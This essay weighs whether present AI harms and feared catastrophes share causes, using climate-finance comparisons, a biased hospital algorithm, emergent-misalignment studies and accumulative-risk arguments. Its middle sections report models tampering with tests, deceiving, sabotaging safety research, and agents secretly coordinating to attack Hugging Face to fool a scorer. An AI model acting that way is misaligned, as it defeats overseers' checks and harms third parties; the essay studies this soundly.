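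Changes in climate finance over time, like a single year's ratio, are weak evidence that mitigation displaces adaptation. Tracked adaptation finance fell in 2023 and then levelled off while mitigation finance kept growing, but a few large investors can move the adaptation total by themselves. One Chinese state bank supplied most of the adaptation money from national development banks in 2024, and private adaptation finance more than halved that year largely because a few big water projects weren't repeated. In the least developed countries, adaptation finance fell by 35% in 2024, but mitigation finance also fell, by 8%, so mitigation cannot have absorbed the money that adaptation lost there.

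Total aid to those countries was shrinking. NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026) reports that development aid fell by 23.3% in 2025, the largest one-year drop on record, and that the United States accounted for 70% of the drop. Many donors tried to protect their climate spending within the smaller budget. Where they succeeded, they had to cut other aid, such as funding for health or schools. Climate spending may therefore now compete more with other aid than adaptation does with mitigation.

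### Malaria, habitats and the climate

In October 2025, Bill Gates published *Three Tough Truths About Climate*, a memo addressed to the coming UN climate summit in Brazil. He argued that climate change was serious but would not end civilisation, and that governments should judge their efforts by human welfare more than by temperature. He noted that money for the world's poorest people was shrinking, and wanted it spent where it would prevent the most suffering, including on vaccines and farming. He told reporters that he would accept another tenth of a degree of warming in exchange for eradicating malaria.

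Climate scientists were mostly unimpressed. Michael Mann of the University of Pennsylvania replied that Gates had things backwards, since no threat to developing countries was greater than the climate crisis. Chris Field of Stanford thought both short-term and long-term investments were necessary. Kristie Ebi, who studies climate and health at the University of Washington, agreed that the UN talks should concentrate on human wellbeing, but thought Gates was wrong to assume that the rest of the world would stay the same while clean technology spread. Michael Oppenheimer of Princeton feared that opponents of climate action would misuse the memo. Donald Trump soon declared that Gates had admitted to being completely wrong about climate change, and Gates called this a gigantic misreading.

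Gates's trade-off between malaria and warming is a poor guide to policy because nobody can offer that choice. Most mitigation money is private and would not go to mosquito nets if people stopped buying solar panels. But an aid minister with a fixed budget does face his question, and she cannot use the advice to "do both" to decide where the next million should go. Gates also wrote in the memo that every tenth of a degree of warming prevented was hugely beneficial, which shows that somebody can take present suffering and future warming seriously and still want to move money from one to the other.

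Conservationists have a similar complaint, that climate change gets too much attention relative to their own concerns. Caro, Rowe and colleagues (2022) argued in *An inconvenient misconception* that climate change is not the main cause of the loss of wild species, though people increasingly talk as if it were. Earlier data supported this claim. In *The ravages of guns, nets and bulldozers* (2016), Maxwell, Fuller and colleagues found that, of 8,688 species that were threatened or nearly so, overexploitation such as hunting, fishing and logging affected 72%, farming 62% and climate change 19%. Yet Legagneux and colleagues (2018) found in *Our House Is Burning* that newspapers in the United States, Canada and Britain gave climate change up to eight times as much coverage as biodiversity.

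The eight-to-one ratio in news coverage does not show that climate change drew attention away from habitat loss, because newspapers might have ignored habitat loss anyway. The thirty-to-one ratio in spending has the same weakness. Whether people have a finite pool of worry is a separate question. Climate change may also harm wildlife far more in the future than it does now, so how much attention it deserves cannot be decided by counting today's threats. But the complaint about climate change's share of attention does weaken one defence of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, which is that climate summits also put global warming before habitat loss. Conservationists dispute whether that order is right, so it is not an agreed precedent.

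### What joint institutions can do

This history doesn't undermine the point of Bengio's question about droughts and rising seas. Gore never claimed that future warming made present droughts unimportant, and Gates did not claim the reverse. They disagreed with their critics about where money and effort should go. The history does count against the idea that the two climate concerns coexist without competing, and that the two AI concerns should therefore be able to do the same. Both climate concerns can be legitimate and still compete for the same aid budget.

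In one respect climate policy should have had the easier task, because mitigation and adaptation depend on each other. Commentators at the London School of Economics say that adaptation will remain feasible only with strong cuts in emissions. Yet less than 2% of the investment that Abraham and colleagues tracked served both.

Joint institutions have helped settle how to divide money between mitigation and adaptation. The Green Climate Fund, which channels money to developing countries under the UN climate convention, aims to split its funding equally between the two. This target means the fund doesn't have to debate the split for every project, although mitigation projects such as solar farms still compete with adaptation projects such as sea walls for the same money.

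The UN's COP31 summit in Antalya in November 2026 showed the limits of such cooperation. Governments were negotiating an overall political agreement that covered both fossil fuels and adaptation finance. According to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026), the European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others objected to a draft that did not mention fossil fuels, and the agreement collapsed. The political roadmap for adaptation finance collapsed with it.

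People disagree about who was to blame. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, blames the EU and says that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on finance. But the objectors included the Marshall Islands, a low-lying country that needs sea walls as much as any, so the dispute was not simply between rich countries that wanted mitigation and poor ones that wanted adaptation. Adaptation also lost less than it might seem, because even the draft, as Ghana's minister complained on behalf of the African negotiators, lacked a clear baseline for the promised tripling.

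Adaptation did better where governments dealt with it separately. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, they agreed that the Adaptation Fund, which pays for projects in developing countries, would serve the Paris Agreement exclusively and that those countries would keep a majority on its board. They also approved more work on indicators of how well countries are preparing for climate damage. Having a separate fund and measures protected some adaptation work from the dispute over fossil fuels but did not supply the missing money. The promise to triple adaptation finance still stands, but governments have not agreed on the baseline.

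## Whether present failures and feared catastrophes have the same causes

If present failures and feared catastrophes have the same causes, people who worry about discrimination and people who worry about extinction have something to work on together. Brauner and Chan propose two such causes, one technical (unreliable design) and one institutional (competition combined with weak accountability).

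Bengio makes a broader version of the claim in his FAQ, where he treats discrimination as one case of misalignment. He also applies the idea to companies, borrowing the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of fossil fuel firms that deceived the public for decades in pursuit of profit. On this view, a biased algorithm, a ruthless company and a rogue superintelligence would all have the same fault, misalignment.

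That breadth makes the claim easier to accept but less useful. If every gap between what people want and what they get counts as misalignment, the term includes ordinary faults such as a leaking kettle, and repairing those would not help prevent extinction. The claim needs a particular mechanism that causes harm today and could also cause a catastrophe. The best candidate is the *proxy objective*, the measurable quantity a system is built to predict or maximise in place of what its makers want.

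### The hospital algorithm that predicted cost

American hospitals run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to help choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial example. The industry estimates that hospitals and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. The researchers had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Unlike most outsiders, they could see the algorithm's inputs, its scores and what later happened to the patients.

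The hospital automatically selected patients whose risk scores were above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

This happened because the algorithm predicted patients' costs, and unequal access to care means the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. In this sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses on average than White patients but cost only 12% more. They went to emergency departments more often and to outpatient clinics less often.

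The researchers then simulated a fairer selection. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, they replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients receiving extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital had yet tried this, but the simulation gives an idea of how many people the choice of proxy had excluded.

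The researchers also retrained the algorithm to use patients' biological data instead of insurance claims, which reduced the bias by 84%, according to PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased*. They measured bias by how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than White patients with the same score.

Brauner and Chan use this algorithm to illustrate the technical cause, but it only partly fits. The algorithm did what its developers specified. They had used cost as a stand-in for health, which looked reasonable by some measures but was the wrong choice. Once the researchers noticed the mistake, they knew roughly how to fix it, whereas people who fear loss of control worry about systems that nobody knows how to fix. Both cases may involve a reasonable proxy that goes wrong when a system relies on it heavily.

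### How harder selection widens the gap

Let T be the target, which is what people want, and P the proxy, which is what the system predicts or maximises. In the hospital, T is a patient's number of chronic conditions and P is the yearly cost of care. Suppose, with invented figures, that the health system spends $1,000 per condition on White patients and $800 on Black patients. Then

P = 1,000 × T for White patients, and P = 800 × T for Black patients.

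If the programme admits everyone who costs at least $4,000, a White patient needs four conditions to get in and a Black patient needs five, which is close to the real averages of 3.8 and 4.8. If the hospital runs short of money and raises the threshold to $8,000, a White patient needs eight conditions and a Black patient needs ten. The gap doubles from one condition to two, even if the algorithm predicts every patient's cost exactly.

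The stricter rule at least selects sicker patients from both groups. A proxy can do worse when a system searches for whatever scores highest, because the system may find something that scores well for the wrong reason. Economists and AI researchers use the name Goodhart's law for the way a measure stops tracking its target well once somebody optimises for it. Bengio mentions that chatbots trained to please human raters may learn to convince the raters instead of telling them the truth.

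Suppose a company wants accurate answers but can only measure raters' approval. T is an answer's accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 10, and P is its approval. The raters judge 999 of every 1,000 answers correctly, so P equals T for those answers, which are equally likely to score any whole number from 1 to 10. The remaining answer is a persuasive falsehood, with an accuracy of 0 and an approval of 12. The system drafts some answers at random and gives the user the one with the highest approval.

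| Answers drafted | Average approval (P) | Average accuracy (T) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 10.2 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 11.3 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 12.0 | 0.0 |

The chatbot becomes much more accurate when it drafts ten answers instead of one, but it becomes unreliable when it drafts a thousand, because the chance that at least one is a persuasive falsehood is then 1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or 63%. Approval rises with each row of the table, so a company that measured only approval would think its product was still improving. Bengio describes this kind of problem when he warns that greater intelligence or power is likely to amplify a slight misalignment.

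But more capability is dangerous here only if the falsehood scores higher than the best honest answer. If its approval score were 9 instead of 12, a wider search would nearly always find an honest answer that scores 10, and accuracy would approach 100 percent.

Giving an algorithm more information can cause a similar problem. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) considers the risk scores that help American judges decide whom to detain. The scores are meant to predict future crime, but the data record only arrests. Suppose two men have the same number of past arrests, and one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the police there catch a larger share of offences, he has probably committed fewer than the other man, yet he is more likely to be arrested again. An algorithm that knows his address will predict arrests better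 but may wrongly rate him as more dangerous.

Their rule is to leave out a piece of information if, among otherwise similar people, it goes with a higher proxy and a lower target, or the reverse. If the proxy differs from the target only by random error, more information generally helps. So a more capable system might have spared some of the Dutch families accused of fraud, or it might have accused the wrong people more consistently, depending on where its errors came from.

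The rule is hard to apply because usually nobody has measured the target. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had records of 25,918 real felony arrests but had to simulate the data on crimes.

### Haste and weak accountability

The Dutch scandal is better evidence for the institutional cause. The families had claimed childcare benefits, and the tax administration used risk profiles to decide whose claims looked suspicious. Brauner and Chan write that the administration replaced human judgment with AI in the name of efficiency, and that the people most affected by automated welfare systems have had little say in that automation.

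The software could not have impoverished anyone by itself. Officials applied the benefit rules so strictly that a family could have to repay its whole allowance because of a small mistake, and for years parents protested without success. The same rules would have ruined families that officials had selected without the software. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The Dutch case is a clear example of weak accountability but hardly one of competition, since a tax office has no rival that might release a fraud detector first. Brauner and Chan's other example, Microsoft's rushed release of a Bing chatbot that threatened and insulted users, fits competition better. The catastrophe Brauner and Chan fear combines both causes, with companies racing each other to hand AI decisions that the people affected cannot challenge.

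Weak accountability also helps to explain bank failures and unsafe cars, so we can learn little about AI in particular from it. A more direct test would be to check whether the companies that cause the most present-day harm also take the most risks with dangerous capabilities, but nobody seems to have measured this. For now, a shared institutional cause is plausible mainly because the incentives are easy to see. Such a cause could exist even if biased software and superintelligence had nothing technical in common.

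### Whether small faults in a model spread

Experiments on language models offer more direct evidence about the technical cause. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that contained security flaws. The model began to give malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming, a result the researchers called *emergent misalignment*.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The researchers asked each model 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something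 illegal or unethical. Models trained on subtly wrong advice gave misaligned answers slightly more often than those trained on obviously wrong advice.

To find out why, they separated the model's internal activity into many features. One feature was most active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Turning it up made a normal model misaligned, and turning it down suppressed the misalignment in models trained on bad data. Their explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text. A villain would give bad advice, so training on bad advice also strengthens the villain's other habits.

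Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, discuss another possibility, that further training partly overwrites a model's earlier safety training. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. But when Zhang and colleagues trained models on real answers to chemistry questions from a public website, even the answers that readers had rated best caused some misalignment, though less than the worst-rated ones. Good chemistry answers seem unlikely to teach a model a villainous character, so some forgetting of safety training probably happens as well.

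The spread is also uneven. Zhang and colleagues mention harmlessness scores that range from 73 to 99 across questions (higher is better), so the scores depend on the question as well as on the bad data.

Emergent misalignment is the best laboratory support for the common-cause claim, because a narrow fault turns into a broad one. But it usually takes a lot of bad data. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, although saboteurs who choose their examples carefully may need far less. Training on ordinary human mistakes, such as faulty solutions to maths problems, produced less than 1% misalignment once the researchers excluded models that had become incoherent. No one in these experiments trained a model on the kind of data that made the hospital algorithm unfair. Those data were accurate records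 of unequal spending, and there is no obvious reason why learning from such records should turn a model malicious.

The evidence on deception is mixed. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that training on wrong answers about subjects such as coding or medicine makes models more deceptive in unrelated, high-stakes situations. But in a small additional test in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), the amount of bad data made no consistent difference. On a deception measure where lower is better, the control model scored 25.15, a model trained on 30% bad data scored 19.21, and one trained on 50% bad data scored 25.42.

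### When models learn to cheat

Reward hacking is closer to the problem of optimizing a proxy, because the model cheats to get a higher score and doesn't need to be trained on bad examples. Wang and colleagues studied a small OpenAI model that learned during training to tamper with the tests that checked its programs. By the end, it did so about 80% of the time. It gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions, but it became more deceptive than a version trained with a stricter grader. It was more likely to give confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task.

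Anthropic found a wider effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. Its researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training programme where cheating was possible. Once the model had learned to cheat, it was also more likely to deceive people and to sabotage research on AI safety. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on those tasks, it still cheated but was much less likely to misbehave in other ways. So whether a small failure leads to a serious one may depend partly on how training presents it.

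An incident in July 2026 showed what reward hacking can lead to outside a planned experiment. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, on computer security problems. It meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

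For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for the safety group Redwood Research. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, as is true of an estimated 30–40% of the target programs in the test.

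This matches the bottom rows of the chatbot table. The target was an honest solution, and the proxy was a pass from the scorer. When no honest solution existed, the agents could raise their score only by cheating. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, so clearer instructions might not have been enough to stop them.

Some of the behaviour is harder to explain as agents pursuing a score. Agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the others. OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, and one researcher suggested this might explain why they followed each other's requests.

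Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so they could not establish whether rewards for earlier cheating had caused it. They also had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 mostly very long transcripts, and the model they used was one of the two that took part in the attack. In an earlier post, METR had called for broader investigations than this one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted them to cover whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause.

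### Where the causes differ

The hospital algorithm and the agents that attacked Hugging Face thus share the proxy mechanism. But the agents could also plan, cooperate and look for ways around obstacles, which the hospital algorithm could not do. When the researchers retrained it to predict something else, it had no means of resisting.

Bengio's account of loss of control depends on this difference. He argues that an AI system with almost any goal may find it useful to preserve itself and gain power to achieve that goal. He is also "quite confident" that people could build superhuman systems that are safe because they have no goals and only answer questions. If he is right, a bad proxy leads to catastrophe only when the system also acts on goals and is capable enough to achieve them even if people try to stop it.

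Bias also has causes that better control of AI would not remove. A system can do exactly what an employer wants and still discriminate, if the employer wants to discriminate or doesn't care. Roytburg and Miller write that AI safety treats alignment as a problem of control, while AI ethics treats it as a problem of justice. They consider the two views complementary, but complementary problems may need different solutions. A perfectly controllable fraud detector would have done little to protect Dutch parents if the officials controlling it had applied the same rules.

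Misinformation fits the technical cause least well. When a propagandist asks for a thousand fake news stories and gets them, the system has done what its user intended, so making AI more obedient to its users would make this problem worse. Misinformation does share a cause, deliberate misuse, with catastrophes in which someone uses AI to do enormous damage. Bengio separates misuse from misalignment when he asks readers to estimate the risk of catastrophe, and the common-cause claim would be clearer if its supporters did the same.

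Some present-day harms do fit the technical cause closely. Wang and colleagues describe an internal version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request, including harmful ones. It sometimes recommended suicide to people who had asked an ordinary question about a problem in their lives. The researchers think the training probably generalised in a way they did not foresee. An error like that could kill a vulnerable person today. It also resembles the kind of failure feared by people who worry about loss of control, because the model learned something its makers had not meant to teach.

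### Whether the remedies carry over

Most people who say that present AI failures and feared catastrophes have the same causes do so to argue that work on one problem should help with the other. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to show that reducing a language model's bias or toxic language also makes it less deceptive.

The closest evidence comes from repairing models that researchers deliberately made misaligned. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and removed almost all the misalignment by training it further on about 120 examples of good code. A similar amount of good health advice reduced the misalignment to 0.5%, even though health has nothing to do with code. This gives some support to the hope that good behaviour spreads as easily as bad. But the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code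 than the one retrained on good code, so the health advice corrected the broader misalignment better than it corrected the original fault. The researchers also warn that light retraining may not fix other kinds of misalignment.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, however, finds that reducing the share of bad training data makes models less deceptive but doesn't solve the problem, and calls data cleaning necessary but insufficient.

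Turning down the feature that responds to toxic speech suppressed malicious answers, which gives another reason to hope. When Wang and colleagues turned the feature up in a normal model, the model sabotaged oversight more and made up more facts, but it was no more likely to pretend it had used tools it lacked. A different feature, which responds to characters lying to each other, did increase that kind of deception. Toxicity and deception therefore seem to be partly separate inside the model, so fixing one may not fix the other. Removing toxic text from the original training data could even backfire. Wang and colleagues cite a study which found that models trained on more toxic text can be easier to detoxify afterwards.

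*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examines "bias spillover" in three small language models, where training a model against one kind of bias changes how it treats other groups. It also suggests that models with general safety training may be too cautious about sensitive characteristics, refusing to answer questions that contain enough information for a fair answer. If it is this hard to predict how a remedy for one kind of bias will affect others, we shouldn't assume that it will also reduce deception.

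Two problems can also share a remedy without sharing a cause. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find several research problems that AI ethics and AI safety have in common, and Roytburg and Miller give examples. Researchers in both fields want to know why a model produced a particular output, and they want people to be able to supervise complex systems reliably. A method for inspecting models might reveal both a hospital algorithm's reliance on cost and an agent's plan to cheat, whether or not the two faults are related. Audits and public oversight could be useful to both fields for the same reason.

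The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers could take two copies of the same model, train one to be less biased, give the other an equal amount of neutral training, and then test both for deception and sabotage.

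## Whether present harms make a catastrophe more likely

According to the pathway claim, a present-day harm is itself a step towards catastrophe, so the claim can be true even if the two have separate causes. Suppose the Dutch government had kept the software but, within a week, repaid the families it wrongly accused of fraud. Repayment would not have fixed any defect that the software shares with more dangerous systems, but it would have reduced the danger if that danger came from thousands of impoverished families losing faith in the state.

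The philosopher Toby Ord defines a *risk factor* as a situation or event that may not threaten humanity's existence directly, but raises the chance of an existential catastrophe or weakens people's ability to respond to one. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) adopts this definition. The usual example is a war between great powers, which need not destroy humanity but might lead a government to use nuclear weapons or fund the invention of something worse.

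A harm that weakens the response to a crisis adds roughly this much to the risk:

C × (F₁ − F₀)

A present harm that worsens a possible crisis adds C × (F₁ − F₀) to the chance of catastrophe, where C is the chance that the crisis happens, F₁ is the chance that it then becomes a catastrophe if the harm is present, and F₀ is the same chance without the harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that a very deadly pandemic has a 10% chance of arriving this century, and that misinformation raises the chance that it ends in catastrophe from 5% to 6%. Misinformation then adds 0.10 × 0.01, or a tenth of a percentage point, to the chance of catastrophe. Almost anything that makes people poorer, angrier or more distracted probably adds a little, so small risk factors are much easier to find than large ones.

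### Making existing dangers worse

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen looked for routes to existential catastrophe that start from AI already in use and don't require machines as capable as people. One route begins with the systems that choose what people see on social media. They favour posts that hold attention, often angry ones, so the public becomes more polarised and less well informed. Politicians then find it harder to compromise on laws against long-term dangers. Citizens also trust their governments less, so fewer accept quarantine, masks or vaccines in the next pandemic.

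Rivalry between states over AI can also raise the risk of catastrophe. It diverts money and attention from other dangers, tempts developers to skimp on safety, and could make a nuclear first strike more likely. Surveillance could lead to catastrophe more directly. A government that can watch everyone might make its repression permanent, and Ord would count that as an existential catastrophe even if everybody survived, because it would destroy humanity's long-term potential.

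Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present all this as a hypothesis. They have evidence that AI already affects politics and information, but they have not measured how much those effects raise the risk of a catastrophe. They also say little about AI's benefits, such as helping people respond to these same dangers. That omission matters less to the pathway claim than it would to a judgement of AI as a whole, because a country could try to reduce polarisation and keep the benefits.

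### Catastrophes that accumulate

Ord also wrote that a catastrophe is "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, thinks this overlooks half of the problem. She distinguishes *decisive* catastrophes, in which a very powerful AI system suddenly does something irreversible, from *accumulative* ones. The standard example of a decisive catastrophe is a superintelligent machine told to make as many paperclips as possible, which kills people so that they cannot switch it off. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken the economy, politics and public trust until a further shock causes a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

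Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made sensible public debate nearly impossible, surveillance is everywhere, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

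Kasirzadeh offers this as a thought experiment and wants researchers to test the idea with computer simulations. Her hypothesis says that a modest disturbance could bring down a weakened society, but the trigger in her scenario is a blackout across three continents, which would be a disaster for a healthy society too. This makes it hard to tell how much of the collapse to blame on the preceding years of manipulation and surveillance.

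She also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that today's world is so interconnected that a local failure can spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. Covid does show how fast trouble can spread, but the same connections also carried vaccines, and most economies recovered, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

### Losing influence without an accident

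In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe that could happen without a final shock. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to workers, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of output. States depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and willing obedience, which has historically given rulers a reason to educate them and extend their rights.

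In this argument, companies replace staff with AI to avoid being overtaken by competitors that do. Workers lose income, and with it their power as consumers and strikers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, while the companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Culture may change too. Ideas that ruined a community used to die out with it, but AI systems could keep spreading an ideology however much it harmed its believers. Eventually people can no longer influence what happens to them, and may be unable to feed themselves.

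None of this requires an AI system to malfunction or rebel, so Kulveit and colleagues think that making each system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it.

The argument supports the pathway claim less than it may seem to, because many of the steps it describes are not harms. People may be glad of a patient AI tutor or an affectionate AI companion. In a simplified model the paper illustrates, wages rise at first and collapse only later, before automation is complete, so someone who looked only for present harms would at first see growing prosperity.

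It also matters what people would lose. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar scenario in three steps: capable AI spreads, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford to live. A generous basic income would prevent the last step. In Kulveit and colleagues' version, a basic income might keep people comfortable while their say over the economy kept shrinking. They consider that an enormous loss too, though it differs from starvation.

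In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for including only feedback that makes matters worse and describing a public that slides towards disaster without fighting back. New technology has often provoked resistance, from the Luddites who broke textile machines in 1811–12 to the screenwriters who went on strike over AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese state's control over its economy to produce different outcomes from the American approach, which would make a single "global and permanent" loss of influence less likely.

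He somewhat overstates the omission. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk allows for partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes and boycotts. The real disagreement is about whether resistance will still work when it is most needed. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers, as the studios still needed writers in 2023. Kulveit and colleagues expect that leverage to disappear as AI takes over the work. If they are right, people have a better chance of protecting their influence now than later. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of revolts like the Luddites' was often short-lived, so they are not a very encouraging precedent. Resistance could also turn into the kind of unrest that Kasirzadeh fears.

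### Unfair systems in critical roles

Discrimination plays only a small part in these accounts, but it is central to *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues, 2023). Bohdal and colleagues worry about what happens when institutions hand hiring, lending, sentencing and medical decisions to biased systems and then train new systems on the results. If software recommends longer sentences for one group, those sentences make it harder for former prisoners to return to ordinary life, more of them reoffend, and their new offences become data for the next version of the software. Members of the same group may also meet biased systems when they look for work or see a doctor, and each disadvantage makes the others worse.

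Bohdal and colleagues compare the growth of bias to compound interest. In their toy model, β is the factor by which AI systems multiply bias, so a β of 1 leaves it unchanged. If, hypothetically, β were 1.1 per generation of software, bias would nearly double after seven generations. At 0.9, it would fall by about half.

Their scenario takes many more steps to reach catastrophe. Institutions short of money or staff find it hard to stop using the systems, protests fail, and some of the people affected turn to violence. Climate change adds to the strain, much as drought may have contributed to the Syrian uprising of 2011. Civil wars in many countries at once could then endanger civilisation.

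There is good reason to doubt several of these steps. People can lower β, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they retrained the hospital algorithm. Hidden bias is also unlikely to start a revolt, because a patient whom the software passes over for extra nursing may never know. When the Dutch parents found out, their protests ended in the government's resignation rather than in violence, though a country with weaker courts and newspapers might have handled the scandal worse. But unrest isn't always a step towards catastrophe. Bohdal and colleagues' examples of what unfairness can lead to include the Indian independence movement, which few people today would want to have prevented.

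### From misinformation to a failed response

The route from misinformation to a mishandled crisis is easier to test, because researchers can measure at least its early steps. AI has to change what people believe, those beliefs have to change how people act in a crisis, and the resulting failure has to be large enough to turn the crisis into a catastrophe.

The evidence that AI can change opinions is now strong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system arguing for it, and then rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included the winners of an online persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world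 champions. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them.

| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Winners of the persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 to 14 |

These shifts are relative to people who had chatted about something non-political. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. In a later experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for charity.

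AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than the coached debaters.

But persuasive AI can spread the truth as well as misinformation. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which chatbots talked people into conspiracy theories and others in which they talked people out of them. In the two experiments, the AI was told to persuade people by giving them information about ordinary political questions. Participants rated the proposals straight after the conversation, so the experiments don't show how long a shift in opinion lasts.

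The effect on a whole country also depends on how many people have such conversations. If 1% of voters had one, and it moved each by 13 points, average opinion would move by 0.13 points. That could matter in a very close contest but would hardly damage a nation's judgement. The share could grow, though, since hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics.

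Studies of the 2024 elections found less AI deception than many people had feared. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who write Normal Tech, examined 78 cases of AI-made election content and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. They thought people could have produced the deceptive content cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year, although Meta has an interest in reassuring people. Neither analysis measured the effect on votes, and both concern weaker systems than those of 2026.

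Counting fakes also misses two ways AI can mislead people. Social media companies use AI to decide which posts to promote, including false posts that people wrote themselves. And once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen discuss both problems, but they also say that disinformation campaigns have been extraordinarily successful with crude fakes, which suggests that a lack of convincing ones was not limiting them.

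Some evidence supports the second step, from beliefs to behaviour. In September 2020 Sahil Loomba and colleagues showed people in Britain and the United States either false or accurate information about Covid vaccines. The false information lowered the share who said they would definitely accept a vaccine by about six percentage points. A drop of that size could matter to a vaccination campaign that is barely reaching enough people. However, the study measured intentions rather than vaccinations, and AI did not produce the false posts.

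The last step is the weakest. Misinformation spread widely during the Covid pandemic, and governments still vaccinated billions of people. The misinformation may have caused many deaths, but it did not bring civilisation close to collapse. A catastrophe would require a much deadlier disease. People who refused a Covid vaccine might accept one against a disease that was killing a third of their neighbours, or they might trust the authorities even less by then. Nobody has good evidence either way, so AI misinformation plausibly adds to the risk of catastrophe, but any estimate of how much is a guess.

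### Which harms would matter most

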